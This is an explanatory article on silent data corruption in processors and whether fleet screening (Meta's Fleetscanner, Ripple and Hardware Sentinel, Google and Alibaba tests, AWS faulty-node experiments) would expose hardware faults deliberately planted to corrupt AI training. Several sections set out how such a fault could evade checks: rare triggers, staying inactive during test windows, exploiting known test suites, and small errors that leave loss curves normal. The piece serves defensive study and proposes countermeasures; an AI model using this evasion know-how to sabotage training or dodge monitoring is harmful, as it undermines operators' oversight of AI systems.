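# Would screening for silent data corruption expose deliberate hardware faults in AI training?

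## Silent data corruption, deliberate faults and what it means to expose one

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without a crash, error code or log entry. For example, a processor multiplies 2 by 3, returns 5, and the program continues with the 5. Companies that run hundreds of thousands of machines have found such processors in their fleets and now test for them routinely, because one bad chip can corrupt stored files, database queries or the training of a large AI model. Engineers designed these tests to find accidental faults caused by manufacturing defects, ageing or radiation. A deliberate fault, which someone put into the hardware on purpose, could produce the same symptom, but it is much less clear that the same tests would find it. No published study appears to have run deliberate faults against a production testing system, so conclusions about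 sabotage are inferred from measurements of real or simulated accidental faults.

### How a chip computes wrongly without an error signal

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook (now Meta) in which a data-processing system kept losing files. The software computed each file's size before decompressing it. For some files it wrongly got 0, so it skipped them. Engineers traced the zeros to one machine, whose system and kernel logs showed no errors, and then to a single processor core, number 59. On that core, the integer part of 1.1<sup>53</sup> always came out as 0 instead of 156, while that of 1.1<sup>52</sup> came out correctly as 142.

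A core can get one power right and the next one wrong because a signal inside it arrives late. A chip computes by sending electrical signals through chains of transistors, and a clock sets when each result must be ready. Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* quotes Janusz Rajski of Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, who traces such errors mostly to weak transistors and "resistive opens", which are partly broken connections. These parts still work, but slightly too slowly. When a signal arrives after the clock tick, the circuit captures a stale or half-finished value, and the next stage processes it like any other. Whether a signal is late can depend on voltage, on temperature, and on the numbers involved, because different numbers send signals down different paths.

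Factories test chips for these faults but miss some. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) reports computational errors at Google that manufacturing tests had missed, and calls the cores that develop them "mercurial". Some chips pass every factory test and degrade only after weeks or months of use.

Many hardware faults do no harm or are detected. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification from the Open Compute Project, an industry body, with four outcomes: the fault doesn't affect the output, the hardware corrects it, the hardware detects it but can't correct it, or it silently corrupts the output. The team, mostly at the chip maker NVIDIA, simulated permanent faults in a detailed model of a data-centre GPU, the type of processor that does most AI training. Only 1.01% of the corrupted values were infinities or "not a number" codes,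 which software commonly checks for. About half were zeros, and nearly all the rest were valid but wrong numbers.

Error-correcting memory does not catch faults in arithmetic logic, because it protects a value only between writing and reading. It stores a few redundant bits with each value and checks them when it reads the value back. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) explains that the common codes repair one flipped bit and detect two, but do not cover errors that arise during computation. If the multiplier has already turned 2 × 3 into 5, the memory stores the 5 with check bits that match it, and the later check passes.

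Checking the arithmetic itself requires a second computation. Running everything twice and comparing the results detects an error but doubles the computation, and correcting the error by majority vote takes three runs. Matrix products, which make up much of the work in AI training, can be checked with less computation using an algebraic method called the checksum test. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) recommends this test as a complement to hardware safeguards. The test covers only operations that have a suitable algebraic identity.

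### One training step

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights *w*. Training changes them in small steps. In the forward pass, the hardware runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss *L*, a single number for how wrong the network's outputs were. The backward pass then works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient *g*. Finally an optimiser moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient. In the plainest version, with step size η:

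$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\, g$$

The standard health signals of a training run are two numbers from this loop, the loss and the gradient norm. A sudden rise in the loss is called a loss spike. The gradient norm is the overall size of *g*, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *g*.

Large runs split each batch over many devices and average their gradients, so that all copies of the model make the same update. With the batch divided equally among *K* devices, an error *e* in one device's gradient shifts the average by *e*/*K*, and this shift reaches every copy. A very large error will still stand out after that division, but a modest one may be hidden by the ordinary fluctuations of training and remain in the weights.

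Operators periodically save the model's state as a checkpoint. When a run goes bad, they typically pause it, look for the source, and restart from an earlier checkpoint. They can also replay a suspect computation, repeating it on the same or another device and comparing the results. Replay works best with deterministic training, in which healthy hardware gives bit-for-bit identical results from identical inputs. Without determinism, small rounding differences between healthy devices make the comparison less clear. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained identical models deterministically on faulty and healthy machines so that they could attribute any difference to SDC.

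### What a planted fault can have that a defect lacks

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls a fault dormant until some input, its activation pattern, makes it active and produces an error. The paper separates natural faults from malicious ones, which people introduce to alter how a system works. (It uses "deliberate" differently, for bad decisions made without malice, such as a risky design trade-off.) For detection, a malicious fault differs from a natural one only in what the person behind it was able to choose.

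That person can choose the trigger, meaning the condition that activates the fault. Certain data values triggered the defect in core 59, but nobody had chosen them. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. According to *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), designers of stealthy Trojans use rare signal values, rare inputs or long sequences of events as triggers so that the Trojan stays inactive during normal validation and manufacturing tests.

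Someone designing a fault could in principle also choose its effect, aiming for errors small enough to pass as numerical noise or restricting them to one kind of computation. A slow transistor, by contrast, corrupts whatever happens to pass through it.

A saboteur can also choose which chips to alter. Defects and wear tend to affect chips one at a time, and much fault-tolerant engineering relies on that. Avižienis and colleagues point out that running a computation on several identical channels is based on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. Two chips with the same planted fault could give the same wrong answer, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the fault. The saboteur could also target a narrow set of chips, such as those meant for export. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) raises the possibility that a government presses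 a foundry or a designer to manipulate exported products.

A deliberate fault may have these properties but need not have any of them. A saboteur might settle for a crude fault that behaves exactly like a defect, and an accidental design bug is also present in every chip of a given model. The properties are therefore a weak test for telling a deliberate fault from an accident.

Several parties have enough access to plant a Trojan. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards agency NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) name the chip's designer, the integrator who combines parts from outside suppliers, and the manufacturer. They add that Trojans can sit in circuit boards or in firmware, the low-level software that comes with a device. They rank the designer as the strongest adversary, because a designer knows the circuit well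 enough to pick a rare trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to find. On their 0-to-10 threat scale, removing the manufacturer from a conspiracy of all three lowers the threat to 8, and removing the designer lowers it to 6. The scale is relative, so the scores show which threat is greater but not by how much.

### Four steps to exposure

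"Exposing" a deliberate fault bundles together several things that can fail separately:

1. The fault activates while someone is checking.
2. A person or an automatic check notices the wrong result.
3. The operator identifies the device that produced it.
4. An investigator recognises the fault as deliberate.

A fault that gets through the first three steps is caught, in the sense that the operator can find the device and remove it. Only the fourth step reveals that somebody planted it. The chance of full exposure is a product, in which each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

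$$P(\text{exposed}) = P(\text{activates}) \times P(\text{noticed}) \times P(\text{identified}) \times P(\text{recognised})$$

Even with a 90% chance at every step, the overall chance is only about 66%. If the chance at any step is zero, the overall chance is zero.

The Facebook case got through three steps, with difficulty. The fault activated in production work, and engineers noticed it because files were missing. To find the machine, they switched on logging at every step across all the worker machines. They then had to reduce a job that ran on a whole cluster to a single thread on one core, and search some 430,000 lines of machine-level code for the failing instruction. Dixit and colleagues estimate that such errors can take up to months of engineering time. The fourth step never came up, and an operator worried about reliability had little reason to take it. Google's customer support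 page *Silent Data Corruption* gives the usual remedy, which is to replace a defective CPU once the company finds it. That is a sensible response to a defect, but if somebody planted the fault across a whole product line, the replacement might carry it too.

Fleet statistics on silent data corruption (SDC) have a related weakness, since they count only errors that someone noticed and that therefore did not stay silent. Computer Architecture Today, a blog on computer architecture research, calls "measuring the SDC rate" a contradiction in terms.

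### How many tests it takes

Screening means testing the machines in a fleet to find those that compute incorrectly. It usually relies on a stress test, a synthetic workload with known correct answers. The test covers a machine only during its screening window, the time when that machine is under test. Because the correct answers are known, errors are easy to notice, so detection depends almost entirely on whether the fault activates during that window.

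Let *p* be the occurrence rate, the fraction of repetitions in which a faulty device gives a wrong result. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*. If the tests are independent, *n* of them all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, and so

$$P(\text{detected}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For 95% detection, the right-hand side has to reach 0.95, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so the number of tests needed is roughly 3/*p*.

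If a fault shows up on average once in 10,000 repetitions of a test, running the test 10,000 times has only a 63% chance of finding it. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 runs. At one second per run, that is more than eight hours on one machine, which brings in no revenue during that time.

Drug regulators use the same rule in reverse. If *n* patients take a drug and none of them suffers a particular side effect, the 95% upper limit on its risk is 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that seeing no cases does not prove the side effect never occurs. Likewise, a machine that passes 30,000 independent tests probably fails less than once in 10,000 tests under the same conditions.

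This calculation relies heavily on the assumption that tests are independent, and real faults violate it. Core 59 always got 1.1<sup>53</sup> wrong and always got 1.1<sup>52</sup> right. So *p* is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, and repeating the second a million times is in effect running one test. Results can also depend on when a test is run, since Ma and colleagues found that errors on their faulty machines came in bursts, with no mismatches during most of the training time.

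Suppose, as a made-up example, that a fault is active during one hour in a hundred and corrupts one repetition in a hundred during that hour. Its average occurrence rate is one in 10,000, so the formula gives a 95% chance of detection from 30,000 tests. If the operator runs them all in a single hour, the true chance of detection is about 1%, because the fault is inactive in 99 hours out of 100. Spreading the same tests over many random moments restores the 95%. Varying the inputs helps for the same reason.

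Those are repairs for faults that occur rarely under test. A fault that is inactive under test has a rate there of exactly zero, whatever it does during training. The formula then gives 1 − (1 − 0)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0 for every *n*, so even another million tests would not raise the chance of detection. A clean record does not reveal the problem either, because the 3/*n* limit applies only to the rate under test, and the rate during training can be anything.

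Accidental faults can fall into this gap too. If a defect appears only when the chip is hot and processing one unusual number, a stress test may never produce both conditions at once. But that is a matter of luck, and because the defect doesn't change in response to testing, engineers on average improve their chances of catching it when they add inputs, vary the temperature or test at other hours. The designer of a deliberate fault could look for a condition that holds in training and not in testing, and might even know the tests, since Google publishes its CPU Check program as open source. However, the fault still has to activate during real training to do any damage, and the more closely a check resembles real training, the fewer conditions are left that separate the two.

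## Meta and Google: scheduled and in-production tests of processor fleets

Meta, Google and Alibaba have published detailed accounts of how they look for processors that compute incorrectly. Most of their measurements concern CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers, though Meta now also uses the same methods on its AI hardware. The accounts show how many accidental faults screening finds and which conditions must be met for it to detect a fault.

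### How common faulty processors are

A core that occasionally miscalculates looks at first like a software bug. Google came to suspect the hardware because its fleet was large enough for the disruption to form a pattern. Govindaraju describes these "mercurial" cores as extremely rare, but Google saw their effects often enough to treat them as a distinct problem. In 2021 the company reported a few such cores per several thousand machines. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, quote that figure and give a more precise one from Alibaba Cloud, where they tested over a million processors during 32 months and identified 3.61 in every 10,000 as faulty.

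Other estimates are higher. In July 2025, Meta reported about one fault per thousand devices. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 1,000 chips per million at Google silently corrupt data, with a range from 318 to 1,857 across eleven hardware platforms. A fleet of 100,000 processors would contain about 36 faulty ones at Alibaba's rate and about 100 at Google's or Meta's. Mitra and colleagues call their platform figures a lower bound because nobody knows how thorough the tests are. About 5,000 chips per million have a defect that factory tests missed, including defects that cause only crashes or other visible errors, whereas the industry expects at most 500.

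How often a faulty chip makes a mistake depends heavily on what it is running. Mitra and colleagues ran many tests on CPUs they already knew were faulty and found a median rate of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. Wang and colleagues repeated tests that each processor had already failed, and in 51.2% of these processor-test pairs the error came back more than once a minute. The chips and tests differ between the studies, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the right test can find in minutes what a general mixture of tests might take weeks to find.

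### Fleetscanner and Ripple

Meta's Fleetscanner tests machines while they are out of production. Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, explain that some part of a large fleet is always in maintenance, for a software upgrade, a repair or preparation for a new job. Meta first moves the machine's work elsewhere, a step called draining. Fleetscanner then picks tests that suit the type of machine and the time available, runs them on known inputs and compares the results with reference values. A machine that gives a wrong answer goes into quarantine for investigation, and the others return to production.

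Meta runs these tests while machines are already idle for maintenance, which avoids extra downtime but ties testing to the maintenance schedule. In a 2022 post, Meta reported that each machine was tested every 180 days on average. By 2025, the tests covered the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. On that shorter cycle, a chip that becomes faulty at a random time keeps running for an average of three to four weeks before its next test, which may still miss the fault.

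Meta built Ripple partly because of failures that occurred between testing windows. Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds on machines that carry on with their normal work, and it covers the fleet in days. Its engineers took test sequences from Fleetscanner and modified them to run beside other programs. They then measured how much the tests slowed down each type of workload and kept that slowdown below a set limit. The 2022 paper compares the two tools on one family of CPU defects:

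| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Machine during the test | Drained | Doing live work |
| Tests run | About 68 million in some three years | About 2.5 billion a month |
| Machine time spent | About 4 billion seconds in some three years | About 100 million seconds a month |
| Average length of a test (calculated) | About 1 minute | About 0.04 seconds |
| Share of faults that only this tool found | 23% | 7% |
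| Time to find the 70% that both found | About 6 months | About 15 days |

Fleetscanner used four billion seconds of machine time over three years, or roughly 110 million seconds a month, which is about the same rate as Ripple. Ripple found the 70% of faults that both methods detected much faster because it ran very short tests across the whole fleet. It also found faults that long, continuous tests missed, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to its frequent switching between test instructions and ordinary work. The 23% that only Fleetscanner found presumably includes faults that need a longer or more intrusive test than Ripple can run beside a live program.

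These percentages are shares of the faults that at least one of the tools found, so they do not give the recall of either. There is a rough way to estimate what both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the overlap. Here the same method gives

$$\frac{93 \times 77}{70} \approx 102$$

faulty machines for every 100 found, which would mean that the two tools together missed only about 2%. But the method assumes that the samples are independent, and Ripple's tests are modified versions of Fleetscanner's. If neither set of tests can trigger a certain fault, machines with that fault do not enter the calculation at all. Google has experience of this. Mitra and colleagues describe many occasions on which the number of new detections fell and the tests seemed comprehensive, until further testing turned up numerous additional faulty chips.

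### Finding bad chips from crashes

Meta's third mechanism, Hardware Sentinel, analyses application exceptions instead of running tests. These are errors that the operating system handles when a program tries to do something impossible, such as reading memory that does not exist. A faulty core sometimes causes them by miscalculating an address or an instruction, so repeated exceptions from the same core suggest that the core is faulty. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms the test-based methods by 41% across different chip architectures, applications and data centres. The company does not define that percentage, but it most likely refers to the number of faulty machines found.

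Google uses a similar rule for crashes of the kernel, the central part of the operating system. One version flags a core if a machine has at least five kernel crashes within 30 days, at least 80% of them on that core, and the crashes occur in at least three different kernel functions. The last condition exists because repeated crashes in one function usually point to a software bug. When Google tested the flagged cores extensively, over 70% silently corrupted data. Fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest were unclear.

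Google also published how it found the defective machines on one widely used server platform. Tests before deployment found 12% of them, and scheduled tests after deployment found another 29%. Crashes and other suspicious events led to 49%, and checks built into important software found the last 10%. Each percentage excludes machines found by earlier methods, so scheduled testing missed 59% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. These figures include machines that crash without ever silently corrupting data, so the figure for silent faults alone could differ.

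Under their rules, both companies look for problems concentrated on particular cores, which makes sense if a defect is a small flaw in one place. Alibaba's data fit this less well. Wang and colleagues found that in about half of its faulty processors, every core was affected, sometimes because the flaw was in a part that all the cores share. Google had reported that it was unusual for a processor to have several bad cores, and Wang and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from the test programs.

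### Why faulty machines pass tests

Alibaba found about 90% of its known faulty processors in tests before production. This does not necessarily contradict Google's experience, because the 90% is a share of only the faulty processors that Alibaba's own test suite eventually found. The total excludes faults that the suite never triggered, some of which Wang and colleagues came across. Silent errors also continued to affect Alibaba's services despite the testing. The researchers attributed this to the gaps between regular tests and the difficulty of reproducing the errors.

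Temperature explains part of that difficulty. On one processor, a certain test produced errors only above 59°C, well within the chip's normal working range but hotter than its idle temperature of about 45°C. Days of testing below the threshold found nothing. Another processor failed one test only if a different test ran first and heated the chip. On a third, errors became rarer after an update to the test software. The tests themselves had not changed, but the new version ran more efficiently and produced less heat.

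The instructions that run just before the faulty one can also affect whether the fault appears. In *ITHICA*, Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) studied more than 3,000 servers that Google had quarantined for suspicious behaviour. Their tool, ITHICA, turns an ordinary program into a test by making the processor execute instructions twice and comparing the results. This works because a defect that has slipped through factory testing often gives different answers to the same calculation, depending on what else is happening inside the chip. ITHICA's checks found 39% more defective servers than the checks on final results already in Google's own test programs.

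The same team took instructions that had failed and ran each one alone in a loop for 100 hours, using the inputs on which it had failed. This reproduced the errors on only one of the servers they examined closely. Running the short block of code around the instruction reproduced them on one more. The others failed only inside longer programs.

Alibaba's researchers had concluded that heavy use of the defective instruction was an important trigger of errors. Vavelidou and colleagues tested this on 22 defective servers that only one of their programs could detect. In 13 cases, another program used the failing instruction more often but produced no error. Frequency may well contribute, but it does not explain most of the 22 cases.

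Google's SiliFuzz tries to cover this huge space of conditions automatically by fuzzing, which means generating large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. It produces short sequences of instructions and favours those that reach new parts of an emulator, a program that imitates a CPU. It then runs them on real chips and compares the results with known answers or with results from other cores. However, tests that exercise all of the emulator's code may still miss some of the chip's circuits. In a comparison with equal running time, SiliFuzz detected 42 defective servers and ITHICA's version of Google's test suite detected 71.

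A confirmed fault can go undetected in later tests. Vavelidou and colleagues took 20 servers that had each failed at least one earlier test and tested each for over 2,000 more hours. The tests detected no errors in six of them.

### A fault that stays quiet during tests

One has to infer from how the tools work whether they would catch a deliberate fault. Such a fault could exploit four differences between testing and production: the timing of the test, the state of the machine, the length of the test and the calculations in it.

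Suppose a fault is active 1% of the time, at moments unrelated to testing. If Meta's fleet had one million machines, Ripple would run about 2,500 tests a month on each machine, and about 25 of those would run while the fault was active. Fleetscanner, which tests each machine about every 50 days, would take about 14 years on average to test a machine while the fault was active. Ripple would therefore have many chances to detect such a fault, but only if its tests included a calculation that exposes it.

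These tests could miss a fault whose activity depends on the testing itself. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance, and Ripple runs on a schedule that Meta sets in advance for each service. Randomising the dates would take little effort and make both harder to predict, but it would not help against a fault that responds to some other sign that a test is running.

**Machine state.** A drained machine differs from a busy one in temperature, memory contents and what the other cores are doing. Fleetscanner relies on these differences not affecting whether a fault appears, but Alibaba's 59°C case shows that they can, even when the fault is accidental. Ripple relies on this much less because it tests machines while they do their normal work. Operators could make out-of-production tests more realistic by first running a typical workload until the chip reaches its usual temperature, and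 keeping the other cores busy during the test.

Ripple's tests averaged about 0.04 seconds in 2022, so a fault that needs a long uninterrupted computation would probably not activate during one. Fleetscanner's tests last about a minute, which gives such a fault more time. But on one of Google's faulty servers, the first error took anywhere from seconds to nearly an hour to appear, even with identical inputs. Occasional tests lasting many hours on randomly chosen machines would catch some of the faults that shorter tests miss, without taking the whole fleet out of service.

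Meta's two test tools, Fleetscanner and Ripple, can catch a fault only if the tests include a calculation that triggers it, and Ripple inherited much of its test content from Fleetscanner. Some people who might plant a fault also know the test programs. Alibaba's 633 tests came from the chip manufacturer. Meta runs a mixture of its own and vendors' tests, and it shares what it learns with vendors. Mitra and colleagues complain that operators and vendors sometimes use tests that are too similar, which makes it hard to estimate how many faults get through. A saboteur who works for the vendor may also know exactly which tests the operator will run.

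Operators could keep some of their tests private, because a saboteur could not design a fault to evade tests that he or she had never seen. According to Vavelidou and colleagues, the large companies already rely mainly on proprietary tests, and the public suites are generally smaller. To save test time at Alibaba, Wang and colleagues propose giving more of the time in regular testing to tests that have found faults before, since 560 of the company's 633 tests had found nothing in the part of the fleet with detailed records. This is sensible for accidental faults, because chips of the same type or batch may have similar weaknesses. But a new, deliberate fault has no such history, so it would be safer to reserve some time for tests that have never found anything.

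Secrecy and randomness do not help much if the trigger is rare enough. For example, a fault could respond to just one of the roughly 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible 64-bit numbers. Even if every chip in the fleet had the fault and each of Ripple's 2.5 billion monthly tests tried a million random numbers, finding the right one would take about 600 years on average. Real work is a better source of tests than random numbers, because a saboteur who wants to corrupt training has to choose a trigger that occurs during training.

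Evidence from accidental faults also supports using realistic tests. Vavelidou and colleagues applied ITHICA to programs representative of Google's everyday workloads and found 11 defective servers that the converted test suite had missed. Zheng, Wang and colleagues report in *SDCs in the Wild* that synthetic tests at ByteDance missed over 60% of the defective GPUs.

### Checking real work

ITHICA executes an instruction twice on the same processor, so it cannot detect a fault that gives the same wrong answer both times. This limitation matters more for deliberate faults than for accidental ones. Vavelidou and colleagues accept it because factory tests should find such faults easily, since any test that uses an affected input exposes them, whatever else the chip is doing. This holds for a defect that affects many inputs, but a planted fault could give the same wrong answer every time and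 still pass factory tests if only a rare input triggered it. Detecting it would require repeating the computation on a different processor, preferably one with a different design.

Some research systems use other cores for this. *Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sets cores aside to validate the computations of cloud software. It detected 87% of injected corruptions with one such core and 96% with four. Mukhanov, Barredo and colleagues (2025) argue that software scanners either have low coverage or take months, and propose small changes to server processors that would let some cores check others. Both approaches would eliminate the screening window for the work they cover, but a planted fault shared by every core would remain a problem.

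Meta describes a version for AI training in which a separate pool of "shadow" machines repeats training steps at random points in the run. If their results differ from those of the live machines, training halts, engineers investigate only the machines involved, and the run continues on replacements. This removes most of the differences listed above, because the timing is random and the test consists of actual training steps. Meta warns that the method requires significant changes to the training algorithm and a lot of extra data movement. To guard against a shared fault, the operator would also have to use different chip models for the live and shadow machines, and the rounding differences between them would make the results harder to compare.

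The protection also depends on how many steps the operator repeats. By the 3/*p* rule again, if the operator repeats a random 1% of steps and notices every error in them, a fault must corrupt about 300 steps before the operator has a 95% chance of catching it. If the operator repeats 10%, that number falls to about 30. Whether a saboteur could do any damage in so few steps depends on how large and how well placed the errors are.

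Mitra and colleagues recommend this kind of sampled checking for accidental faults because a defective chip will make errors repeatedly, but it can be slow, judging by their own measurements. They inserted checks into thousands of training workloads on AI accelerators, covering 1% of the running time. On chips known to be defective, the median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one in about 1,100 hours. If the checks are active only 1% of the time, that is one detection in about 110,000 hours of operation, or more than 12 years for a single chip. Some chips fail far more often than the median, and errors may come in bursts, but light sampling will probably leave many faulty chips in service for a long time.

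Hardware Sentinel avoids the problem of windows and sampling because it can analyse exceptions from all of a machine's work. A deliberate fault could not go undetected just by being inactive during tests. But Hardware Sentinel would miss a fault that only changed numbers and never caused an exception. Many accidental faults already behave this way. Wang and colleagues found that when Alibaba's faulty processors corrupted double-precision numbers (the standard 64-bit format for fractional values), 99.9% of the errors changed the value by less than 0.02%. A training program would normally continue with such a number. If a planted fault affected every core equally, no core would stand out even if exceptions occurred. Operators could also compare exception rates between chip models and production batches, which would help detect a fault shared by every core but not one that causes no exceptions.

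### What happens to a chip after it fails

Operators who find a bad chip rarely learn why it is bad. Mitra and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of the bad chips Google detects go back to the vendor for detailed analysis, because the analysis takes many engineers several months. The vendor cannot reproduce any fault in 36% of those chips. Vendors often cannot run the operator's full workload, so they tend to repeat their own manufacturing tests, which the chip has already passed, sometimes under harsher conditions.

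A planted fault with a narrow trigger would probably end up among those unexplained 36%, alongside accidental defects, design bugs and some working chips that engineers sent in because they could not tell which part of a system had failed. The company that supplied the chip also runs the investigation, which is a problem if that company or one of its employees is the suspect. An operator worried about sabotage could send some of the unexplained chips to an independent laboratory, with the exact program and conditions under which they failed.

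## Amazon's fifteen rejected nodes: what loss and gradient curves showed

Operators normally take a machine out of service when it fails a fleet test, so few people see what it would have done to a training run. Ma and colleagues, a team from Harvard and Amazon Web Services, got temporary access to fifteen such machines and trained language models on them. Altenbernd and colleagues, who simulated faults instead, explain that training on faulty hardware is rarely feasible and hard to control. The fifteen machines therefore offer rare direct evidence on whether the loss and the gradient norm reveal a real defect.

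### The tests that rejected them

Each node is a server with several accelerators, the chips that do the training. After a node arrives in the data centre, the cloud provider tests the communication between its accelerators and puts their arithmetic units under heavy load. It also trains a small language model on the node and compares the outputs with precomputed correct values. This last test is deterministic, so even a tiny difference reveals a fault.

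The provider repeats the tests when a customer returns a node but can't run them while the customer is using it. A large training run can last for months, and a node may develop a fault during that time. Some of the fifteen nodes passed the tests at first and failed them only after a period of training.

The researchers paired each rejected node with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. They used the XLA compiler to make the training deterministic by fixing the order of every calculation. They confirmed that all the healthy nodes agreed exactly, so any difference within a pair had to come from the faulty node.

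### Separating one error from the next

A single error changes the inputs to every later calculation, so later results differ even where the hardware works perfectly. To measure errors one at a time, the researchers had to stop them from spreading, which they did at two levels.

At the finer level, the researchers compared the faulty and healthy nodes several times within each training step. Each layer of the language model has an attention submodule, which combines information from different words, and a feed-forward submodule, which processes each word separately. Whenever a submodule finished, the researchers recorded the differences between the two nodes' outputs and overwrote the faulty node's values with the healthy node's. They did the same in the backward pass. Each submodule therefore started from correct inputs, so any mismatch came from that submodule's own computation.

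At the coarser level, they let errors spread within a step and compared the gradients at the end of it. They then copied the healthy node's updated weights to the faulty node, so that both began the next step from the same point. If *g<sub>j</sub>* is the healthy node's gradient at step *j* and *g′<sub>j</sub>* is the faulty node's, the largest relative error during the run is

$$\max_j \frac{\lVert g'_j-g_j\rVert}{\lVert g_j\rVert}$$

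where the bars stand for the overall size of a list of numbers, calculated in the same way as the gradient norm. Finally, the researchers removed all corrections and let the errors accumulate. The submodule comparison used a 16-layer model and ran for 4,500 steps. The other two pre-training experiments used a model with the same design as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has about eight billion parameters, and ran for 2,500 steps.

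The comparisons seem to have affected the faults. On Node 14, the submodule comparison found one brief burst of attention errors in over 4,000 steps, but the step-level comparison found wrong gradients at every step. Ma and colleagues think the extra communication left the accelerators less busy, which made errors rarer. So a check inside a training job can suppress the fault engineers are looking for, even when nobody designed the fault to respond to checks.

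### What happened on the faulty nodes

The nodes differed greatly in how often they produced errors. The table shows nine of the fifteen. Its last column covers fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower task. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six multiple-choice question sets, once per set on each node.

| Node | Wrong values in attention outputs (forward pass) | Largest gradient error | Fine-tuned models, out of 6, whose answers differed from the healthy node's |
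|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% | 6 |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% | 6 |
| 1 | 1 in 65,000 | 3.7% | 6 |
| 6 | 1 in 580 million | 0.4% | 6 (two with zero accuracy) |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 3.7% | 4 |
| 13 | None | 0.4% | 1 |
| 3 | None | Practically 0 | 5 |
| 2 | None | 0.2% | 0 |
| 12 | None | 0.2% | 0 |

At the worst moment on Node 10, the wrong attention values in one layer were off by an average of 1,120 times the correct value. But the gradient as a whole changed little, and its largest error on any node was 5.1%, on Node 11.

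An error of that size hardly affects the gradient norm. If its direction is unrelated to that of the true gradient, the two are roughly perpendicular, and the norm is about √(1 + 0.051²) ≈ 1.0013 times its correct value, an increase of 0.13%. Even if the error pointed along the gradient, the norm would change by only 5.1%, and gradient norms usually vary by more than that from one batch to the next.

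The loss was no more informative. When the researchers let errors accumulate during pre-training, the loss on every faulty node stayed nearly identical to the healthy node's, with no spikes. Node 10 made errors consistently, and its loss still looked normal in both pre-training and fine-tuning. Meanwhile, the weights on the faulty nodes moved steadily away from the healthy ones. Node 13's weights matched exactly until about step 450 and then began to drift quickly. An engineer who saw only the loss curves could not have picked out the faulty machines. (A checksum test on the matrix products did little better, since it flagged errors frequently on only one node.)

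Fine-tuning on the fifteen faulty nodes produced 90 models. Of these, 28 gave exactly the same answers as the healthy node's model. Another 60 gave some different answers, but their accuracy was within about four percentage points of the healthy model's, and often higher. The remaining two scored zero.

Both of those came from Node 6. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, its loss spiked near the end of training and the final model scored 0%. The model trained on the healthy node scored 90.8%, and the original model scored 56.3% before fine-tuning. Random guessing would score above zero, so Node 6's model had probably stopped giving answers in a recognisable form. Nodes 4 and 7 also had loss spikes on this task, but theirs came midway through training, which recovered, and both final models scored 90.3%.

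The pre-training measurements gave no sign that Node 6 was dangerous. Seven other nodes made more errors in their attention outputs, and its largest gradient error was only 0.4%. Node 3 looked almost perfect in pre-training but changed five of the six fine-tuned models, while Nodes 2 and 12 made errors in pre-training but none that affected the answers after fine-tuning. A faulty node's behavior in one kind of training is evidently a poor guide to its behavior in another. This is a problem for any fleet test that relies on one small training run, and the designer of a deliberate fault could exploit it.

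### Why the weights drifted at a similar rate

On most of the faulty nodes, the weights drifted away from the healthy weights at a similar rate, although the error rates differed by factors of millions. This is because ordinary training causes most of the drift after a fault starts it. Each gradient depends on the current weights, so once an error has made the two sets of weights differ, the nodes calculate different gradients even when both are working correctly, and those gradients push the weights further apart. Ma and colleagues attribute the speed of the drift to a "sharp" loss surface, on which a small change in the weights has a large effect on the loss and its slopes.

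Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this without faulty hardware in *The Butterfly Effect*. They made two copies of an image-recognition network, altered one slightly and trained both deterministically on the same data. Changing a single weight near the start of training was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, meaning that a network with weights between theirs performed worse than either. The distance between the copies grew at almost the same rate regardless of the size of the change.

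In the same experiments, a small change had much less effect if it came even 0.5% of the way through training. Ma and colleagues ran the first 2,500 steps of a 100,000-step schedule, so Node 13's drift began at about 0.45% of the full schedule. A fault that started halfway through a real run might cause slower drift, although small image networks and large language models may not become stable at the same point.

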